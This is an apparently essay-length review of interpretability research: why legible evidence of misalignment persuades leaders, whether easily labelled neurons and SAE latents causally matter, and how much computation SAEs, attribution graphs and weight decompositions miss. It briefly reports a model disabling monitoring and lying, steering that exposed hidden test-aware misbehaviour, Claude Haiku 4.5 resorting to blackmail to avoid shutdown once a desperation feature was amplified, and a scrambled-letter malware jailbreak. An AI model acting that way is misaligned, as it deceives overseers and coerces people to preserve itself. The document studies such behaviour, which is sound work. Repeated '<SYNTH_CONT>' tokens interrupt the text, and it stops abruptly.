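Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that evidence of misalignment probably has to rest on behaviour people can understand before anyone will act on it. Suppose a probe indicates that a model is scheming, but the model has never visibly done anything wrong. Withdrawing the model would be expensive, and the company's leaders would have to trust a tool whose errors they can't judge. If they had a log of the model switching off its monitoring and then lying about it, they could read the log themselves.

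This is a reason to prefer a legible finding over an equally true but less legible one. If leaders would act on the log 60% of the time and on the probe 5% of the time, the log is twelve times as useful for stopping a release. Researchers can still use internal methods to search for such behaviour. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering against the model's internal signs that it recognised a test produced misbehaviour that anyone could read.

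Greenblatt and Dai agree that findings have to be understandable to the people in charge. They disagree about problems that nobody can yet demonstrate. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose AI adviser warns that a strange powder will explode. The lord doesn't know enough to check the claim by reasoning, and testing it would mean mixing explosives at home. Leaded petrol is a real example, since its harm became visible only after decades of large-scale use. If leaders act only on behaviour they can see, explaining such problems to them will achieve little until the damage has begun.

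Greenblatt's point also makes Wentworth's worry more serious. If only visible misbehaviour persuades leaders, training it away removes the evidence that might have persuaded them.

Dai suggests getting around the lack of demonstrations by convincing leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist, so that they don't rely only on the ones they can see. The warning is sensible, and it applies equally to testers who work from a list of known harms. But it would be just as true after another ten years of research, so leaders would also need a way to tell when they had waited long enough.

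### Observations that would separate the two views

A record of delayed releases would test whether leaders wait for visible problems to be fixed. For each delay, it would list the problem leaders gave as the reason, the other problems researchers had raised, and the dates of the fix and the release. If releases regularly followed soon after the fix while more obscure problems remained open, that would support Dai. If release dates hardly depended on which visible problems were open, researchers could solve those problems without worrying about speeding up releases. Timing alone could mislead, since a company may rush a fix to meet a release date it has already chosen.

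An experiment could test what persuades leaders to delay a release. Researchers would describe the same risk, with the same stated probability, to officials and executives, and would randomly assign each person one of three forms: a log of the model's bad behaviour, a measurement of its internals, or a written argument with no demonstration. Each person would then decide whether to delay the release at a realistic cost. If the written argument led to nearly as many delays as the log, Dai's plan of explaining obscure problems could work even for problems nobody can demonstrate. If only the log led to delays, people working on obscure problems should first look for ways to demonstrate them in a model's behaviour.

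## Do easily named units have more effect on a model's output?

Some of Dai's critics suspected that the research problems people find easiest to understand are usually the important ones. The similar guess that easily named units in a network have more effect on its output is easier to test, because researchers can score a unit's label, then remove the unit and measure how the output changes. The results so far are mixed, partly because most studies measured legibility or causal importance only indirectly.

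### Neurons that respond to one class

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "truck". A neuron that is active only on pictures of dogs is very easy to name. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured this with a class selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience:

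$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity on all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 1 for a neuron that is active on only one class and 0 for a neuron that is equally active on all classes.

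The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss rose on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, meaning that more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on the larger ImageNet collection, removing selective units raised the loss no more than removing others.

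Units in early layers were less selective and removing them did more damage, so pooling all the layers could by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation within each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

But class selectivity is a narrow measure of legibility. A neuron that detects vertical edges is easy to describe, yet its selectivity would be low because dogs and trucks both have vertical edges. Early layers contain many such simple detectors, so some of the important units with low selectivity may be easy to name. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they tested selectivity only for whole classes.

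### Training a network without selective neurons

Ablation can miss neurons that back each other up, and it shows only what happens when a neuron disappears from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, got around this by changing how networks were trained. They added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \, \overline{SI}$$

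where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity during training, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

They tested this on an 18-layer network and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Penalising selectivity raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%, while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network, and it got worse only below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, another network lost only about two percentage points of accuracy with almost no selectivity. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the lowest setting, and at a high setting accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

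The networks' selectivity might have spread over mixtures of neurons, where measuring single neurons would miss it. Leavitt and Morcos checked by searching for the most selective mixtures they could find, and these had become less selective too.

The experiment is good evidence that an image classifier can be trained to work without selective neurons. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which may still rely on the selective neurons they have. People choosing which neurons to study in an existing model need to know what that model relies on.

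### Selective units that do matter

Leavitt and Morcos also review several studies with contrary evidence. In 2018, Amjad and colleagues confirmed that removing selective neurons one at a time does little, but when they removed many neurons in sequence, selectivity looked beneficial. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a class-selective unit could lower accuracy on particular classes while raising it on others. If accuracy on dogs falls by ten points and accuracy on ten other classes rises by one point each, average accuracy doesn't change. A researcher interested in one behaviour could therefore miss an important unit by looking only at average accuracy.

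The effect of removing a unit also depends on what the unit is selective for. Ukita found in 2018 that removing neurons tuned to edge orientation did more damage than removing less tuned ones. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues reported in 2019 that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective units. But when Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a text model, the effects on performance were mixed.

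Selective neurons may also have most of their effect during training, before anyone studies the finished network. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in a 50-layer ImageNet network over 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

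The network never fully recovered when the researchers penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training, but it learned about as well as usual if they waited even one epoch. They suggest that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can use crude class detectors in earlier layers as a shortcut. The selective neurons that remain in those earlier layers would then mostly be left over from this initial stage.

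Removing selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. But at every stage, removing random neurons from the early and middle layers did more damage than removing selective ones. Selective neurons mattered more than random ones only in the last layers, as one would expect so close to the network's final choice of class. Being easy to name may therefore be a better sign of a neuron's importance near the output than in earlier layers.

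### When a clear explanation goes with mistakes

A single concept is a crude label for a neuron, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used a program to build longer labels. The program combined up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and searched for the formula that best matched a neuron's activity. Each formula's score was the area where both the formula and the neuron were active, divided by the area where at least one of them was. One neuron in a network that classifies scenes was labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". An older method had labelled another neuron "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general.

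Mu and Andreas then measured how accurate the whole network was on inputs that activated each neuron. In the scene classifier, the correlation between a neuron's explanation score and this accuracy was 0.31. In a language network that had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it, or does neither, the correlation was −0.60.

The language neurons were easy to explain because they followed crude rules. One was active when the second sentence contained a word such as "sitting" or "sleeping", and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". That shortcut often works on the training data, but the task requires comparing what the two sentences mean, which a neuron that a few word-matching rules can describe is probably not doing. The scene network's concepts, such as water and towers, were relevant to recognising scenes, so a neuron that closely matched one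 was more likely to be detecting something useful.

These figures do not measure how important the neurons were. They give accuracy while a neuron is active, not the change in accuracy when it is removed, and some pictures are easier than others. A neuron that causes mistakes also has a large effect on the output. Mu and Andreas used the explanations to insert words or image patches that changed the networks' answers in predictable ways. An easily named neuron that is associated with errors is therefore worth studying for someone looking for faults.

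### Ninety dictionaries compared

The more recent work on language models mostly concerns SAE latents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, giving each SAE an average interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, the researchers amplified 100 latents in each SAE, and a judge model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2, separately for expressing the latent's concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low.

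They compared the two scores with Kendall's rank correlation, which works on pairs. Two SAEs agree if the one with the more readable latents also steers better, and disagree if it steers worse. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The 90 SAEs make 4,005 pairs, and $\tau$ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means the two rankings agreed on about 65% of the pairs and disagreed on 35%. Choosing between two of these SAEs by readability would be better than chance but still often wrong.

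Readability was a better guide for the sparsest SAEs. Among those with about 50 active latents per token, $\tau$ was 0.54, or about 77% agreement. Among those with about 520, $\tau$ was −0.22, but there were only 15 SAEs at each level, so the negative value could easily be due to chance.

The researchers suspected that many latents were no good for steering. They turned up each latent and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, then favoured the latents with the largest changes. This method doesn't use labels. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. Part of that gain may be luck, because the researchers tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

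After this selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that for the best steering features, interpretability is "at best irrelevant". That goes too far, because this correlation, unlike the first, uses the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score. An SAE whose latents already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretable SAEs could still have the best steering scores after selection.

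Both correlations also compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether readable latents steer better than unreadable ones within a single SAE. The steering score itself depends on the label, because the judge looks for the latent's stated concept. A latent with a strong effect but a wrong label would get a low rating. This should make good labels look more useful than they are, yet the relationship was fairly weak.

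### Two features for "green"

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that looked alike but had different effects on a model's output. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, both features seemed to be about green. They were active on the same word of the prompt, the texts that activated them most were similar, and both directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing.

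The two features had different effects because they influenced different later features. The first was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. The second was connected to features for naming colours, including one that made the model say "green". The researchers therefore asked for the hex value of green while suppressing the first feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The first feature did have an effect, but only on a kind of prompt that its label did not suggest testing.

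The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one. If it put the right feature in position $r$ out of $n$, the score was

$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and random guessing averages 0.5.

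| Information given about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The texts people normally use to label a feature were therefore barely better than guessing. In a group of four, a score of 0.457 means the right feature ranked about 2.4 on average, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. With all the information, it would rank about 2.1.

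Ten groups is a very small sample. A judge that ranked each group at random, and repeated that ranking each time it saw the group, would score 0.355 or better on ten groups of four about one time in ten. The team also picked groups in which the usual descriptions looked alike, so the test shows how little those descriptions help in hard cases. They may help much more in telling a colour feature from one for legal disclaimers. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

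The same problem came up in a safety test. The team tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Turning up one of the features made it blackmail, while the others had no effect. That feature was connected to later features for acting on desperation, and the others were connected to features for talking about it. An auditor who looked only at the label "desperation" would have had no good way to choose between these features.

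### One feature with many effects

A label also suggests that a feature does roughly the same thing each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests this by removing one latent on many prompts and comparing the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. Treat each change as an arrow $\Delta_i$ in a space with one dimension per token. The average agreement between the arrows is

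$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. If removing the latent always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions, $C$ is 1. If the changes have nothing in common, it is near 0.

The study covered two kinds of latent in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The first kind came from a task about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE design, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

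The second kind came from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only three of the 239 selections of such latents had a single consistent direction. This makes sense because a latent that helps the model copy may always play the same role, but it has to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another.

These copying latents could matter a great deal, since removing nine of them cut the model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. The researchers found the nine without using labels, by selecting latents that were active on at least 90% of the task's prompts. A person who reads the texts that activate such a latent may see only unrelated words, because the texts share the job the model has to do. The paper doesn't score the labels, so it doesn't show whether these latents are harder to name than others.

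### Why activity alone does not settle effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical reason for such mismatches. Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when the behaviour occurs. Guo and colleagues compare these discovery scores with the effect of intervening. Let $H$ be the model's activity, $F(H)$ the log-probability of its answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activity. For small changes, the average effect is

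$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ is the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activity changes.

Running a model on ordinary text shows only how it responds to the activity that such text produces, and an intervention usually produces a different kind of activity. Suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, and we would infer from a probe trained on it that raising it by one raises the output by one. But raising the first number alone does nothing to the output. Ordinary text can't reveal this because the two numbers always change together.

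Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A discovery method selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the one ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the model's activity only a quarter as much as removing the top-ranked one did. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their main results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

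Their broader test covered four models and eleven tasks. When removing a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer became more or less likely in 91 to 97% of cases, while probes were right in only 17 to 35%. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They often predicted no change because they read only the last position in the prompt, and many of the latents were active only earlier. The gradient's predictions also failed for most latents when the researchers steered very strongly.

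Guo and colleagues tested discovery scores, but much of their argument also applies to labels, because labels are also based on a latent's activity. Two models could have identical activity on every text but use a given latent differently in later layers, and the latent would get the same label in both. Labels could still be a good guide to a latent's effect on output in practice, since training might tend to produce latents that are both readable and influential, but checking this requires intervening on the latents or at least computing gradients.

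### Readable labels in untrained networks

Latents can get good labels even in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They trained SAEs on both the real and the random models, then had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE and score the labels. The scores were similar in many settings. Labels from the random models scored noticeably lower at the smallest size, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

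The likely explanation is that a random network preserves patterns in the text. It turns the word "coffee" into the same list of numbers each time, and its random layers transform that list in a consistent way. An SAE can pick up the resulting pattern, and the label "the word coffee" will be correct. To confirm that scores could fall, Heap and colleagues ran a control in which every occurrence of a word got a fresh list of random numbers. The SAE then had no consistent pattern to find, and the scores dropped to about chance.

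In the simplest case, the mathematics is short. Let $z$ be a long list of facts about the text, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and let the matrix $D$ give each fact its own direction, so that the activity is $x = Dz$. If a layer multiplies this by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same facts are still there, each with a new direction. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small experiments with random networks the structure still survived, and the networks may even have made it sparser. Heap and colleagues don't know which of these effects matters more in the Pythia models.

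The random models' latents did differ in one respect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent active only on "coffee" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four words has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to stay low, because many latents responded to only one word or a few.

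Choosing latents by how well their labels score could therefore favour ones that respond to single words, which are about the easiest to describe. Some of these would exist even if the model had never been trained. A random network predicts text very badly, so none of its latents does anything useful, however good the labels are. This means a high average score can't be treated as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The comparison doesn't show that well-labelled latents in trained models are unimportant, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say that SAEs may capture much more from trained models than from random ones.

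Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 spots with no real response, about 500 will appear to respond at the usual 5% significance level.

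Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from a version of BERT with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. Unlike the salmon, though, the random network contained real information, because words such as "terrible" affect its activity consistently. It would be a mistake to conclude from the probe's success that the network had computed the sentiment.

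The first remedy Méloux and colleagues propose is to run every method on a randomised copy of the network as well, and to count only what exceeds that baseline. When they did this for probes, some false discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects shrank considerably. They call this a very low bar, because a label can exceed the baseline and still describe something the model never uses.

### Scores and effects for the same random sample

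None of these language-model studies samples latents at random and reports both the ablation effect and the interpretability score of each one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim came closer. They sampled single weights at random and found that those with larger effects were easier to describe. But they studied unusually sparse models, and a weight is a much smaller unit than a latent.

In a direct test, researchers would draw perhaps 1,000 latents from a public dictionary without looking at their labels. They would score each label, then measure how much the model's output changes when they remove the latent but keep the SAE's reconstruction error. They would publish both results for every latent, including those whose removal did nothing. With 1,000 latents, the margin of error on a correlation would be about 0.06 either way, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero. They could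 also score labels from a randomised copy of the model to see how high scores get when the model has learned nothing.

The analysis would have to allow for how often each latent is active. Roughly, a latent's average importance is

$$I \approx f \times d$$

where $f$ is the share of tokens on which it is active and $d$ is the average damage per active token when someone removes it. A latent active on one token in ten that adds 0.01 to the loss each time has an importance of 0.001. One active on one token in 100,000 that adds 5 has an importance of only 0.00005, though it does 500 times as much damage when it is active. Labels might be a good guide to $f$ and a poor guide to $d$, or the reverse, so the study should report both.

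A random sample could also miss the few latents that matter most. If 50 latents in a dictionary of 65,000 account for most of a model's performance on some task, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain one of them or none. Researchers could use gradients to estimate the effect of every latent, remove the 100 with the largest estimates to check that those effects are real, and then measure what share of the 100 have good labels. They should also remove some of them in groups, because backup latents can hide the effect of removing one at a time.

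## How much of a model's computation do named features leave out?

Ranking every latent in a dictionary by its effect would still miss anything the dictionary doesn't contain. Interpretability researchers have measured this remainder in several ways, with results ranging from a minor flaw in their tools to most of the model.

### Three measures of what is missing

The simplest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained. For activity $a$ with average $\bar a$ and reconstruction error $\varepsilon$,

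$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \bar a\|^2}$$

Unexplained variance measures only the size of what an SAE misses. Suppose one direction in a layer accounts for 99% of the variance but has no effect on later layers, while another accounts for 1% and determines whether the model refuses a request. An SAE that reproduced only the first direction would leave 1% of the variance unexplained, but it would miss the direction that determines refusal.

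Researchers can instead replace the real activity with the reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss rises. Whether the rise looks large depends on what it is compared with. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took apart a small language model with a loss of 2.71. One of their reconstructions had a loss of 2.99. If deleting the same parts had raised the loss to 8, say, the reconstruction would have recovered 95% of the difference. But the original model reached a loss of 2.99 after 9.4% of its training. Loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, so a small rise can equal the improvement from most of a model's training.

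A third option is to count the prompts that researchers can explain to their own satisfaction. This measure comes closest to what people mean by understanding, but it depends on the researchers' standards and their choice of prompts.

The first two measures overstate how much of the computation named features capture, because they count every latent as explained even if nobody can say what it means. When Paulo and Belrose replaced latents with predictions from written explanations, the model did about as badly as it did without the layer.

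### Predicting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE errors are surprisingly predictable. This matters because purely random errors would hide no mechanism. Using public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from a layer's activity to the SAE's error on 150,000 tokens, then tested it on 97,000 others. The map predicted about half of the error vector, and a similar fit predicted over 90% of the variation in its length. Results ranged across SAEs from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its length.

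Missing ordinary features would produce this pattern. Suppose the activity is a sum of features, $a = \sum_i z_i d_i$, whose directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles. If an SAE lacks the features in a set $M$, its error is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_{i \in M} z_i d_i \approx \Big(\sum_{i \in M} d_i d_i^\top\Big)\, a$$

because $z_i \approx d_i \cdot a$. The bracket is a fixed matrix, so a linear map can predict the error. In the middle layers, this part of the error also shrinks as SAEs get larger and learn more features. Much of what today's dictionaries leave out may therefore be ordinary features, some of which would be easy to name. But the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted suggest that some linear error would remain even in enormous SAEs.

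In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same size however large the dictionary was, as long as the number of active latents didn't change. To see whether it contained features, the researchers trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part may still contain some features.

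The model uses both parts of the error, including the nonlinear part. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Some of the nonlinear error may still come from the SAE. A linear map from the SAE's output predicted half of this error, but partly because researchers compute the error by subtracting that output. A better method of choosing which latents should be active, with the same dictionary, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error. Nobody yet knows whether this error is a flaw in the SAE or computation that doesn't divide into separate directions.

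A larger SAE may also help little on the tokens where SAEs make their biggest errors, since these were mostly the same for large and small SAEs. If they include the tokens where a model behaves dangerously, researchers could add millions of latents and still understand that behavior poorly.

### Latents that are active too often

Researchers also neglected some latents already in their dictionaries. Most latents are active on a tiny share of tokens, but dense latents are active on more than a tenth of tokens, and sometimes on half. They are hard to name from the texts that activate them, and they conflict with the idea of a sparse dictionary. Researchers suspected that they were artefacts of training, and some added penalties to remove them.

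In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training causes dense latents, using a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They deleted the directions that the dense latents cover and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training caused dense latents, the new SAE should have had them too, but it had almost none. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still had dense latents. The dense signal is therefore part of the model's activity.

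Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activity can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. The researchers then looked for what these quantities were and described six types:

| Type | What the latents track or do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance |
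| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in this particular text | Steering moves the continuation towards that topic |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how certain the model is of the next token | Removing one pair makes the predictions more certain |
| Alphabet | Promote or suppress words with a given first letter | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share the letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | The type of word predicts when the latent is active |
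| Principal-component | The direction in which activity varies most | A close match in direction, but no known function |

The context-binding latents show why the usual labels failed. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model with such pairs and asked a judge model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge couldn't tell in 2 to 5% of cases for the most effective pairs when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents seem to work like a slot that holds the current topic, so a label naming any one topic would usually be wrong.

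Critics of legibility bias can cite this episode. Researchers treated some of the most frequently active latents in the dictionary as a nuisance, and many of these turned out to track things a model needs all the time, such as its place in a sentence. Defenders can reply that interpretability researchers corrected the mistake themselves, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had worked on removing dense latents, was one of the paper's authors. They can also argue that an unnamed mechanism is often just one that nobody has studied properly yet.

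But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Earlier researchers had found signals for position and certainty in language models, which gave the team an idea of what to look for. The remaining latents may be harder to explain, or they may contain less to find.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

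A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic try to show this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. They train a transcoder to imitate the outputs of all the model's neuron layers with sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every later one.

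A graph has nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it is connected to $t$. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. For example, when the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

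The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so each graph also has error nodes, which stand for the difference between the imitation and the real activity. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, because the method can't show what produced them.

In a small 18-layer research model, the transcoder's version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts when it ran without the error nodes. The researchers excluded easy prompts by testing only those the original got right with less than 80% confidence. In one example graph, features and prompt words supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output came from paths that started at the prompt rather than at an error node. The second figure is lower because the gaps compound over multiple steps. If features supply 80% of the input at each of two steps, a researcher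 can trace only 64% of the influence through both.

Making a graph readable leaves more of the computation unexplained. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes. After light pruning, one graph had 236 nodes, and features and prompt words supplied 87% of the important input. That share fell to 70% at the default setting, which left 55 nodes, and to 58% at 27 nodes.

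Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They call their published cases a biased sample and think even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is a rough impression based on prompts the team chose, so it doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what the model does. But it gives readers a rough success rate, which critics of striking examples have long asked for.

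The failures are systematic because the graphs take attention as given, so they can't show why a model attended to one word and not another. When the model had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature active after "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Error nodes caused a different failure when Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why the model refused a request for malware with the letters scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find the source of the refusal. Transcoders tend to do worst on text unlike their training data, and people who write jailbreaks deliberately look for unusual text. Coverage on ordinary prompts may therefore overstate coverage during an attack.

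### Taking apart the weights

SAEs and transcoders describe a model's activity, which is the result of its computation. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, take apart the weights that do the computing. They write each matrix of weights as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part reads one direction $v_c$ and writes to one direction $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is the remainder. A second network predicts which parts the model needs at each token. Training pushes down the number of needed parts while requiring the model's output to stay about the same when any combination of the other parts is removed.

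Without the last condition, a program could make up one part for each training text that simply reproduces the model's answer. These parts would account for every text perfectly, but they would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. The condition excludes them because they would interfere with one another as soon as more than one was left in.

The researchers tested the method on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 working parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. The parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. The method also covers attention, which is held fixed in Anthropic's graphs, and found parts spread over several attention heads.

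| What the researchers kept | Loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every part with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts that the method marks as needed do about as well on their own as a model with a tenth of the training, so the other 98% also contribute to the model's performance. OpenAI researchers had earlier found a figure of 10% when they replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. The new method does about as well while replacing almost a whole model, but the comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

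The researchers also searched for the most damaging way to remove only parts marked as unneeded. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts can therefore wreck the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues want better results, but they don't think a decomposition should survive every attack, since a search can exploit random interference that never matters in practice. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

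They also note that the model is tiny by current standards and that they studied only a few of its behaviours. They add that their graphs show which parts influence which others, but not how the parts combine in the nonlinear steps where much of the computation happens. Models trained with few connections, such as those by Leo Gao's team, avoid some of this difficulty, but that doesn't help with existing models that were trained differently.

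### A model with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, tried to find out how small a model has to be before people can understand all of it. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The most closely studied ones find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number $x_t$ at a time and update a few neurons $h_t$:

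$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W h_t + w x_t)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Under ARC's standard, which doesn't mention names, an explanation must yield an estimate of the model's accuracy from its weights, without running the model on examples. ARC then compares this estimate with one from random sampling using the same amount of compute. Sampling is hard to beat because 10,000 random lists are typically enough to estimate the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time to within about 0.2 percentage points.

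ARC uses a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. The test adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts in an explanation are and how surprising the model's accuracy remains given those facts. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. This penalises explanations that merely list everything the model does.

The results for three models were as follows:

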